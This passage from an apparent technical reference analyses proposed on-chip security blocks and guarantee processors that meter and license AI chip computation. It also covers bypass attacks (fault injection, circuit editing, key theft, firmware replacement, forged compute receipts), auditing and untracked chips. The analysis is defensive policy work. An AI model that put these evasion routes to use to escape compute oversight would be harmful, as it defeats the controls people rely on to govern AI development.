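Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle, would use far more energy over a day. Wenger and Hutter estimated that their smaller processor, without signature checking, would leak 1.4 microwatts on a 130 nm process and 54 microwatts on a 90 nm process. At the higher rate, 10,000 copies would leak about half a watt, or 47,000 joules a day. Leakage on a 4 nm process could be quite different, but a designer could avoid most of it by switching off each checker between licences, because only the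 usage allowance and the circuits around it have to stay on.

The counters would probably use more power than any other part of the blocks, because they run whenever the chip does. Assuming each flip-flop uses one femtojoule (10^-15 joules) per clock cycle, 10,000 64-bit counters running at 2 GHz would draw 1.3 watts. With two spares per block, they would draw 3.8 watts, or about 0.5% of the H100's power limit. Splitting each counter so that the lowest eight bits run at full speed and the other 56 update only once every 256 operations would cut this to about an eighth.

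### What a manufacturer would give up

One per cent of an H100 is about 8 mm². Nvidia's largest chips are already about as big as the manufacturing equipment allows, so the blocks would have to replace something else on the die. HWCooling puts the limit at around 800 mm², which is about the size of each Rubin die.

The blocks might replace some of the processor cores. Each of the 144 cores in the full H100 design would take up 5.7 mm² if the cores filled the whole die, or 2.8 mm² if they filled half of it. Eight square millimetres would therefore displace between one and three cores, or 1 to 2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Nvidia already sells H100s whose core counts differ by far more than this. Wccftech lists a version with 114 working cores, 14% fewer than the main one.

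The company could instead give up some memory. One per cent of the H100's transistors could store about 16 MB, a third of its L2 cache. This would slow some programs more than others, as the experiments with smaller caches showed.

Losing 1% or 5% of a chip's performance to the blocks would be small compared with the normal pace of improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell. If that improvement took two years and progress was steady, a 1% loss would set a manufacturer back by about six days, and a 5% loss by about a month. A competitor whose chips had no blocks would keep that advantage in every generation, so manufacturers would have less reason to object if the requirement applied to all of them. Any effect on manufacturing yield or reliability would add to these losses.

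## Bypass routes and how far redundancy protects

Petrie's paper lists the ways an attacker might get past the blocks and suggests countermeasures. The table condenses that list. The last column, on whether success against one chip would help with others, is this reference's own judgement. Figures in this section without a named source are the reference's own calculations.

| Attack | What it would have to achieve | Main countermeasures | Would success carry over to other chips? |
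|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing licences | Make a block accept an old licence | Nonces that never repeat | Only if many chips produce predictable nonces |
| Avoiding gated logic | Do useful work on routes that no block controls | Audits showing that several blocks control every route | Yes, by copying the program |
| Inducing faults | Make a block skip or misjudge a check | Many separate blocks, randomly timed checks, fault detectors | Mostly not |
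| Physical editing | Rewire blocks without damaging the working logic beside them | Very small features, many blocks, spare counters, enclosures | No |
| Extracting secrets | Read a key stored on the chip | No stored secret in the main design, a different key per block in the others | Not if every key is different |
| Tampering in design or manufacture | Build in a way to bypass or misuse the blocks | Audits of the design and of sample chips | Yes, to the whole production run |
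| Breaking the cryptography | Produce valid licences without the signing key | Well-tested algorithms, several kinds per chip | Yes, to every block using that algorithm |
| Stealing signing keys | Sign licences at will | Protected storage, quorum signing, a key per batch | Yes, to every block using those keys |
| Destroying signing keys | Stop anyone from issuing licences | Backups in several places | Yes, but it disables the chips |

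### Unlocking one chip and unlocking 10,000

Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the cost of unlocking the first chip matters much less than the cost of unlocking each one after it. A laboratory could spend $100 million unlocking a single chip without threatening that goal. But if that money produced a program that bypassed every block, the other 9,999 chips would cost almost nothing to unlock.

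With physical editing, by contrast, the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each contain 100 million blocks. A machine that edited one block per minute would need a week for one chip and 190 years for all 10,000. At one block per hour, it would need 14 months and 11,400 years.

Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit thousands of chips individually, even for a state with its own chip-analysis laboratories. That seems right at one block per hour, but at one block per minute a project with 100 machines could finish in under two years, so the conclusion depends on edits being slow or often going wrong. Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, which would be present in every chip in a production run.

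An attacker who has mapped one chip can use the map on every chip with the same layout, so even an attack that works on one chip at a time gets easier after the first. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests varying the designs so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of chips. It also notes that AI accelerators last about three years, and that attackers would have to start again with each new generation if manufacturers fixed the known flaws.

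### What the number of blocks adds

Suppose an attacker gets past any given block with probability p, the blocks fail independently, and one unsuccessful attempt ruins the chip. The chance of unlocking a chip that needs all n of its blocks is then p^n. If p is 0.999, this is 37% for 1,000 blocks and 0.005% for 10,000.

| Attacker's failure rate per block | Chance of unlocking 1,000 blocks | Chance of unlocking 10,000 blocks |
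|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 10^43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

Redundancy helps a great deal against an attacker who makes occasional mistakes, but very little against one who almost never does. With 10,000 blocks, it stops helping much once the attacker fails on fewer than about one block in 10,000.

Ruined chips also cost money. If bypassing each block carried a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, an attacker who wanted 10,000 unlocked chips would use up about 27,000 if each chip had 1,000 blocks. At the $30,000 per H100 that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses, those 27,000 chips would cost about $800 million, most of the $1 billion budget of Petrie's main attacker. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the attacker would use up about 220 million chips.

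Nobody knows the real value of p, because nobody has published an adversarial test of the blocks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that researchers without help from AI chip designers could start testing some anti-tamper methods on FPGAs. Such tests might reveal logical flaws and show how blocks respond to faults, but not how hard it is to edit a circuit made with the newest manufacturing processes.

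The formula also assumes that a failed attempt ruins the chip. This is plausible for physical editing, because Petrie places the security transistors right beside the working ones. But an induced fault may do no damage, and the attacker can then try again. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and the opened blocks stayed open, unlocking 10,000 blocks would take about 10 million attempts. That is a lot of work, but it grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

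Petrie's countermeasure is a detector in the block that resets the block's allowance when it senses a fault. If any detector could reset the whole chip, each detected attempt would erase all the attacker's earlier progress, but false alarms would be a serious problem. If each detector gave one false alarm every 1,000 years, a chip with 10,000 detectors would reset about ten times a year, and a site with 10,000 such chips would have a reset about every five minutes.

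Requiring every block to work would also make some honest owners' chips fail. If one block in a million is faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will fail. If one in 100,000 is faulty, nearly 10% will. Manufacturers would want the chip to tolerate a few faulty blocks, but even a small tolerance would greatly weaken the lock. If the chip could run with up to five of its 10,000 blocks locked, an attacker with a p of 0.999 would succeed 7% of the time instead of 0.005%. With up to ten locked, the attacker would succeed 58% of the time.

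A manufacturer could instead switch off the whole core that contains a faulty block, as it already does with defective cores. This would not work for blocks on routes that all the cores share, so those blocks would have to be extremely reliable.

### Flaws that open every block

The formula p^n does not apply if a single flaw opens all the blocks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker finds such a flaw, and that p is otherwise 0.999. The chance of unlocking the chip is then 0.01 + 0.99 × p^n, which is 37% with 1,000 blocks, 1.004% with 10,000 and 1% with 100,000. Beyond about 10,000 blocks, the only way to make the chip noticeably safer is to reduce the risk of a shared flaw.

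The blocks share a circuit design, so a logic error that made one accept an invalid licence would make every copy do the same. Their random number generators are separate circuits, but they share a power supply and are at similar temperatures, so the same disturbance might make all of them predictable. Combining several sources of randomness in each block helps only if at least one source withstands the disturbance.

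A manufacturer could also weaken every block at once, by accident or on purpose, and so could a mathematician who broke the signature algorithm. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found in existing cryptography "have always existed", so somebody else may have found them earlier and kept quiet. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but nobody could switch a chip that has ECDSA built into its circuits.

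### Mixing several designs

Petrie's mix of block designs is meant to limit shared flaws, and could also vary the physical layout. If four designs each had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that all four were flawed would be one in 100 million.

The real improvement would be smaller, because engineers working from the same specification can misunderstand it in the same way, and the four designs would probably share a manufacturer and an authoriser. If half of each design's 1% risk came from causes common to all four, mixing them would reduce the overall risk only to about 0.5%.

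The number of blocks of each kind matters as well. Suppose a chip has 9,000 ECDSA blocks and 1,000 hash-based ones. If somebody breaks ECDSA, only the hash-based blocks still protect the chip, and an attacker with a p of 0.999 would succeed 37% of the time instead of 0.005%. To withstand such a break, the chip would need enough blocks of each kind to protect it without the others, and all useful work would have to pass through every kind.

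If a chip's security blocks use different algorithms, its designers don't have to predict which algorithm will fail. But a chip that needs every kind of block to work will stop if one kind malfunctions or its key is lost.

### Protecting the signing keys

A thief with the signing keys could unlock chips without touching their circuits. Quorum signing reduces this risk because no single organisation can issue a licence. Suppose five organisations each hold a share of the key and any three can sign. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has a 0.12% chance of getting enough shares, compared with 5% for a single key held by one organisation.

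The same arrangement also protects against lost shares. If each organisation has a 5% chance of losing its share, there is a 0.12% chance that too few remain to sign. Requiring all five to sign would make theft extremely unlikely, but would raise the chance of losing the ability to sign to 23%. Backups would reduce that risk but create more copies that thieves could steal.

With ECDSA, the organisations can jointly produce one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key, so the blocks need no extra circuitry. Hash-based keys are harder to divide, so a block could instead check several complete signatures in turn, each with its own public key. This would take longer but use largely the same circuit.

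The organisational side is less developed. A related proposal would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Ansari rates it as "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would manage the keys or what would happen if a government did not respond. Licences that last for days leave time to follow up with a slow signatory, but three of the five organisations could still shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

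Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a smuggler had 10,000 chips drawn evenly from ten batches, one stolen key would unlock only 1,000 of them. This protection depends on storing the keys separately, since a thief who found all ten in one place could unlock every chip.

Batch keys would complicate manufacturing. Because the public key is part of the circuit, changing it requires at least one new photomask, the stencil used to print a layer of the chip. A manufacturer making a million chips would need more than 100 versions of that mask to keep every batch below 10,000. Larger batches would be cheaper, but a single stolen key could then unlock more chips than Petrie's goal allows.

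Neither quorum signing nor batch keys would help much once a thief had the keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends key revocation, a common feature of cryptographic systems that lets the operator cancel a stolen key. Petrie's blocks cannot support revocation because their keys are permanent. The authoriser could only try to find the affected chips and have them replaced.

### Doubts about security on the chip itself

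*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds hardware security problems "uniquely severe" when the chip that does the AI work also has to police it. The report appeared in July 2025, two months before Petrie proposed the embedded blocks, so its criticism is of on-chip mechanisms in general.

The industry's record is a problem because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' hardware security features. Chip companies also seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release. The report describes most high-performance chips as poorly designed for security, partly because they do not confine security functions to dedicated circuits, which would be simpler to protect.

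Better engineering could address those complaints, but others are harder to avoid. Making a chip more secure can reduce its performance or delay its release, which gives manufacturers a reason to accept weaker protection. The regulator may distrust the companies that design and build the chip, and the owner controls the building where it runs. Flaws in the circuits usually cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

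The report therefore describes advantages of separate monitoring devices, which engineers could design for security without compromising the AI chip. On-chip mechanisms, according to the report, are likely to have irreparable flaws unless companies make a major effort, particularly if the mechanisms are complex or need to change over time.

Petrie's blocks avoid some of these weaknesses. They are dedicated security circuits with very few functions, and the main design stores no secret. Their rules never change, which leaves less room for mistakes than in a processor that interprets many kinds of policy. But a flaw found in testing would still delay the whole chip, and nobody could repair the blocks after release.

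Ansari objects that the blocks lack a common enclosure. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget once designers add fault detectors and the usual defences against side-channel attacks, in which attackers infer secrets from measurements such as power use.

The budget is too small, but side channels are not the main reason, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret to leak. The fuller estimate of about 98,000 transistors already includes a fault detector.

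Petrie relies on the difficulty of editing the chip, rather than an enclosure, to protect the blocks. AI chips have features smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, and an attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. He also suggests hiding some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer beneath a stack of memory chips.

The small size of the blocks' features is a reasonable defence against attackers with ordinary equipment, but a less convincing one against a state. Petrie's claim covers only the most common tools, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reports that focused ion beams and electron microscopes are becoming cheaper and easier to obtain. The number of blocks may therefore be a more durable defence than the size of their features.

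Having many blocks also does not make tampering evident. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines a protection as tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack. An unlocked AI chip might look and behave exactly like a licensed one, and finding an edited block could require taking the chip apart. By the paper's definitions, the blocks are at best tamper-resistant, meaning that some attackers, but not all, cannot afford to attack them.

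An enclosure, one of Petrie's possible countermeasures, could supply the missing evidence. It would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat without giving attackers a way in. It could also make repairs difficult, and if it shut down the chip when it detected tampering, even rare false alarms would disrupt a large site. A simple seal that inspectors could check would avoid most of these problems.

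### Checking the chips that leave the factory

Buyers and foreign governments would want to know that finished chips contain the blocks as designed, and that nobody has added a way to bypass the blocks, leak data through them or shut the chips down. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey the methods for such checks and conclude that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining several methods, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Those chips would surely include a large AI accelerator with a built-in off-switch. The paper also proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

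Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If a factory altered every chip, taking apart a single one could reveal the tampering. If it altered 10,000 out of a million, auditors would need a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $9 million, before any laboratory work. If the 10,000 altered chips were among four million, auditors would need to sample nearly 1,200 for the same chance, which would cost about $36 million.

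The auditors must choose the sample themselves, from chips that have already left the manufacturer's control. Otherwise a dishonest manufacturer could give them unaltered chips and deliver altered ones to a favoured customer. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* assumes that the analysis destroys the chip, so nobody will have fully inspected the chips that people use.

Inspectors remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then traces the wires, works out the circuit and compares it with the approved design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by working on different layers of many copies at once, but this would destroy more chips.

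Reading the images is becoming easier to automate. In *SAMSEM*, Paar, Fischer and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image-recognition model to identify the metal wires in electron-microscope images. They used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. When the model was trained on seven of the chips, it had error rates as low as 0.72% on new images of those chips and 5.53% on the other seven. Training on all 14 lowered the rate to 0.62%.

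That accuracy is impressive for a general tool but too low to clear an AI chip without further checks. Suppose a security block has 20,000 wires and the software misreads 0.62% of them. Inspectors would have about 124 false differences to examine in each block, or about 1.2 million across 10,000 blocks. Comparing the copies would help, because random reading errors should fall in different places, while a deliberate change to every block would appear in the same place each time. Petrie's proposal to use several physical layouts would make this comparison harder.

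Inspectors might need to examine only a small random sample of a chip's blocks. A saboteur who wanted to unlock the whole chip by altering its blocks would have to alter most or all of them, so the sample would probably include an altered one. Even if the saboteur altered only a quarter of the blocks, examining ten would give a 94% chance of finding at least one altered block.

But the saboteur could leave the blocks alone and add a hidden route around them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding up inspections by scanning only the security module, but warns that the module could be a decoy with no real control over the chip. Petrie's blocks control circuits all over the die, so inspectors would have to check the surrounding connections too, which could mean examining most of the chip.

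Inspectors may be able to examine some features without destroying the chip. The hardware blog bunniestudios describes using infrared imaging to set an upper limit on how much memory a chip contains, which can expose hidden memory. Similar images might show that a circuit is present where each security block should be, but they could not show how its transistors are connected, because infrared light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, many times the size of the smallest features on an AI chip.

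Factory records can help connect the inspected chips to the rest of the production run. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes using digital signatures and hashes to link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips. This would make it harder to swap a file or chip unnoticed, but a dishonest factory could still sign false records.

Checking that a chip matches its design would not reveal a backdoor in the design itself. To find one, outside experts would need to study the design files, which chip companies guard closely, and confirm that the final layout came from those files. Repeating the conversion from files to layout could take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and might not produce exactly the same layout. Inspectors could instead work backwards from the layout to the circuit, using methods that the industry already applies in patent disputes and failure analysis.

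## What the count can and cannot prove

A security block limits how much work its gated logic can do but does not report how much the logic has done. While the block is intact, the logic cannot perform more operations than the block's licences allow. The block in Petrie's main design has no secret key, so it cannot sign a statement about itself, and it sends out only a random nonce. The account below of what an authoriser could learn from this is this reference's inference, and figures in this section without a named source are its own calculations.

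A nonce is 128 random bits, which anyone can generate. The authoriser therefore cannot tell from a nonce whether it came from a chip at all, let alone which chip sent it, where that chip is or how much allowance it has used. An owner who had secretly scrapped 1,000 chips could keep requesting licences for them with numbers generated on a laptop, and the authoriser would notice nothing unusual.

The authoriser knows how many licences it has issued, which sets an upper limit on the total work of all intact chips. Suppose it issues 30 days of licences for 10,000 chips. These allow intact chips to do at most 300,000 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. The owner could move some chips abroad, leave others idle, or share the licences between the approved chips and 10,000 smuggled ones, but the total would stay within the limit. The real total could be much lower,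 because chips lose their allowance in power cuts and no chip can use a licence issued for a made-up nonce. The limit assumes that nobody has stolen the signing key or bypassed the blocks.

Petrie's alternative block without random numbers would allow a separate limit for each chip. Its nonces contain a permanent block ID, so a licence for one block does not work in another, and an owner could not use the licence on a smuggled chip. The authoriser would need the manufacturer's list of each chip's block IDs. Requests would still prove very little, because the ID is not secret and anyone who has read it can copy it into a request.

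### What reporting would require on the chip

Petrie suggests signed records as future work. Each block would sign a statement of the computations it had allowed, and together the blocks would produce a "tamper-resistant, distributed audit log". Each block would need a private key, a circuit that can sign, and a running total of its operations. The allowance could not serve as the total, because every licence raises it.

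If each block held a private key, attackers could try to extract it, so the block would also need defences against side-channel attacks. ECDSA requires a new secret number for every signature. If a faulty random number generator produced the same number twice, anyone with both signatures could calculate the block's private key and sign false reports.

Power cuts would be a smaller problem. An owner might switch off a chip to erase a block's running total before the block reported it, but the authoriser could treat every missing report as full use of the licence. The reports would also be small. An eight-byte total and a 64-byte signature from each of 10,000 blocks come to 720 kB per chip.

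The AES variant already stores a secret key in each block, so it could report its total with less extra circuitry. The block would encrypt the total with a number chosen by the authoriser, who would decrypt the message and check that number. However, the authoriser has the same key, so it could have written the report itself. A domestic regulator might not mind, but the report would not convince a rival government.

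Petrie also suggests licences that permit only certain jobs or certain model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A block beside a switch has access only to the packets passing through it, which is too little to identify a model. Some other part of the chip would have to hash the weights as they loaded and pass the result to every block, and an attacker could then concentrate on that part. Licences tied to weights would suit a finished model better than one in training, because training changes the weights at every step and nobody could list the permitted values in advance. A licence for training would have to specify the program and data instead.

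Chandra and colleagues treat limiting computation and reporting it as separate tools. The licence sets the limit, and an attestation provides evidence of which model ran and how much computation it used. They also separate checking facts from judging what those facts mean, such as whether an AI agent caused harm, and allow people to challenge the judgements. Hardware can help check the facts, but a more elaborate chip would not settle the judgements.

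### From chip-days to training runs

Laws and treaty proposals usually limit training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. It can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of running time × peak operations per second × utilisation

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chip achieves 40% of this peak, it performs 3.5 × 10^19 per day. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

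A count of clock cycles does not measure utilisation, so the authoriser would have to assume 100% to be certain that nobody exceeded a threshold. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations, it would have to issue fewer than 116,000 chip-days of licences, but a normal run of that size, at 40% utilisation, needs about 290,000. An honest developer would therefore run out of licences at 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the legal limit. Counting floating-point operations instead would remove this problem.

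The proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. Those four are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their thresholds for total training compute into H100 time at 40% utilisation.

| Training operations | What the proposals would do | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 H100s |
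|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher: start monitoring | 290 | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | Scher: prohibit | 29,000 | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah: prohibit; Miotti and Aguirre: require a licence | 290,000 | 29 days |
| 10^27 | Miotti and Aguirre: prohibit | 29 million | 7.9 years |

Usage allowances are much better suited to the higher thresholds. At 10^27 operations, the authoriser would have years to notice that one developer was using an extraordinary number of licences. At 10^22, a day's licences for 290 chips would cover the whole run, so the authoriser would have to know what the chips were doing.

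### What the operations were for

Training a model and using it both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. With 10^25 operations, a developer could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or use the model to generate 50 trillion tokens. An adder's count would be the same for both. The two activities also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and developers then train it to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. Much of the computation in this kind of training is therefore ordinary generation.

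The counts also do not show which chips were working together. If 10,000 chips each used a day of allowance, they might have been training one model or doing 10,000 unrelated jobs. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers might split a task into parts that each stay under the limit, even if the limits are built into tamper-proof hardware. Ansari adds that developers can get around training thresholds through fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, or distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another. In both cases, most of the relevant computation may have happened long before the final run.

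Even a perfect total for one model would be a poor measure of its abilities. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25.

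The disclosure immediately raised doubts about agreements that rely on monitoring computation. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may already be sufficient to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more computation. The correction is fair but only partly answers the concern, since some models under the threshold were also at the frontier.

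Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects what the computation achieved. But it leaves out later reinforcement learning, which a count would include. Regulators would still need to test the finished model.

### Finding out what the chips did

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records that would show how a company used its chips. The company would log the GPU-hours of every job, along with details such as the chip type, the time and who ran it. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

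In their example, research to improve AI capabilities takes 66% of a company's computation without restraint and 20% under an agreement to slow down. The total could be the same, so an embedded block's count could not distinguish the two cases. The count could still help an auditor check whether the company's log was complete. If a company held licences for 100 million GPU-hours and logged only 60 million, it would have to show that its chips had left the other 40 million unused or had lost that allowance. If it logged more hours than it had licences for, either some of its chips ran without licences or the log is wrong.

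Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that with additional measures auditors could still keep the error to about 6%. Sorting the jobs is difficult even without cheating. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

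Companies could start reporting before any new chips exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computation, along with its plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

Regulators could also try to infer the type of work from measurements. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work. Even if every developer were honest, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If ten jobs in 1,000 were large training runs and the classifier made errors 5% of the time, it would detect nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 other jobs. Regulators could use such results to decide where to send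 an auditor, but the results would not be reliable enough to accuse anyone of breaking a treaty.

### Chips outside any count

Embedded blocks cannot count computation on chips that lack them, which at present is every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of these chips outsiders could trace. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. These figures are given as numbers of chips,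 but the total is so close to Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents that they may be in that unit instead.

A million H100s working together at 40% utilisation would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three days. The missing chips are probably scattered, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million only as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But 1% of them could pass 10^25 operations in a month.

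Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. In a separate search for very large data centres, Epoch AI identified facilities that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner hides the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

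This puts the limit of reliable detection at about the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie wants to prevent, which is 10,000 chips or more. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^25 operations, so inspectors would have some time to find it by other means. If better algorithms made 10^24 operations enough for a dangerous model, the same site could train one in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement.

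If every new chip had security blocks, unmetered chips would become a small share of the total fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired any chips, unmetered chips would hold 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But the amount of unmetered computing power would not fall until those chips wore out or somebody removed them.

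Old chips also stop being useful for the most advanced work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Epoch AI data to estimate that this happens 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator with a fixed threshold, because old chips can still reach it however far the frontier has moved.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. The registry would have to include older chips, so that nobody could stockpile them at an undeclared site. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, and they would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. New chips are easier to track than old ones because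 so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and they consider covert factories for frontier chips infeasible today.

### A guarantee processor that reports

A guarantee processor could produce the signed reports that Petrie's main blocks cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes one that has its own private key and can read some of the AI chip's internal state, as well as the data and instructions passing in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure around the processor and the AI chip, a separate circuit erases the key and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

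The processor could calculate the total number of operations from the instructions, without monitoring every adder. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, that is 1.1 trillion operations, which would take an H100 about a millisecond at its peak speed. The calculation is this reference's own illustration, and it works only if the chip carries out the instructions that the processor reads.

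Tracking a large training run requires guarantee processors on many chips to work together. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposal in which each processor attaches a "receipt" to the intermediate results it sends, showing how much computation went into them. The next processor adds its own computation to the total and sends an updated receipt with its results.

Adding up the receipts would count the same work many times. Suppose 10,000 chips each do one unit of work and then share their results, so that every chip has a receipt for 10,000 units. Each chip then does one more unit, and they share again. If the processors simply added the receipts, they would get about 100 million units, although the chips had done only 20,000. The receipts must therefore identify the earlier work they include, so that the processors count it only once.

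With reliable receipts, the processors could jointly sign a statement that a model was "trained with less than *X* total FLOP" without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. They could also confirm that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips, or sign the results of a standard test. The records could be extended when a model is later fine-tuned, which would address one of Ansari's loopholes. But the processors could only confirm what was run on chips in the scheme. A developer could bring in a model trained elsewhere, so the processors would have to reject models without receipts or label their history as unknown.

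The enclosure must be stronger to support promises about future work than to support reports about past work. For reports, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if inspectors would notice tampering on a large number of devices. For promises, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can get past the rules, because a government that has decided to break a treaty may not care whether anyone notices.

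### Counters already on the chip

Existing performance counters measure much more than Petrie's blocks would. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic to other chips and to the host computer. These could show how hard a chip worked and whether it exchanged a lot of data with other chips.

The readings are only as trustworthy as the firmware that collects and sends them. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so ordinary users cannot easily install a version that reports false readings. But Petrie and Aarne describe a common physical attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this attack can accept the replacement firmware.

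Regulators could compare the counters with evidence from outside the chip, such as power records. An H100 that reported 5% of its maximum work while drawing close to 700 watts all month would need an explanation. A cheat could avoid that mismatch by reporting false but believable numbers, so comparing power records would probably expose large false reports more often than small ones.

How much the counters can prove depends on who controls the hardware. If a cloud company owns the chips and rents them out, its customers usually cannot change the firmware or tamper with the circuits. The company can use the counters to check what its customers did, and a regulator that trusts the company may need nothing more. If the company itself wants to hide a training run, the counters provide much weaker evidence.

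### Testing Ansari's comparison

Ansari prefers counters for domestic regulation and guarantee processors for international agreements, mainly because of how well each arrangement would resist an attacker. The choice for domestic regulation is sound as long as the regulator trusts whoever controls the firmware. But Ansari also lists the blocks under "on-chip compute metering", a monitoring mechanism, which overstates what they can do. Petrie's main design keeps thousands of counts that nobody outside the chip can read or verify. An enclosure around the blocks would make them harder to bypass, but they would still have no key to sign with. They fit much better under Ansari's other heading for them, hardware-embedded off-switches.

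The single point of failure in a guarantee processor may also be more serious for reporting than Ansari's comparison suggests. An attacker who unlocks one chip with embedded blocks gains the use of that chip, but one who extracts the key from a guarantee processor might be able to falsify the history of an entire model. They could train the model on thousands of uncompromised chips, pass the finished weights through the compromised processor, and have that processor sign a receipt for a tiny amount of work. Other processors would accept the signature. Auditors might catch this by asking for the earlier receipts or re-running part of the declared training, so a large agreement should not accept one device's signature as sufficient evidence of a model's history.

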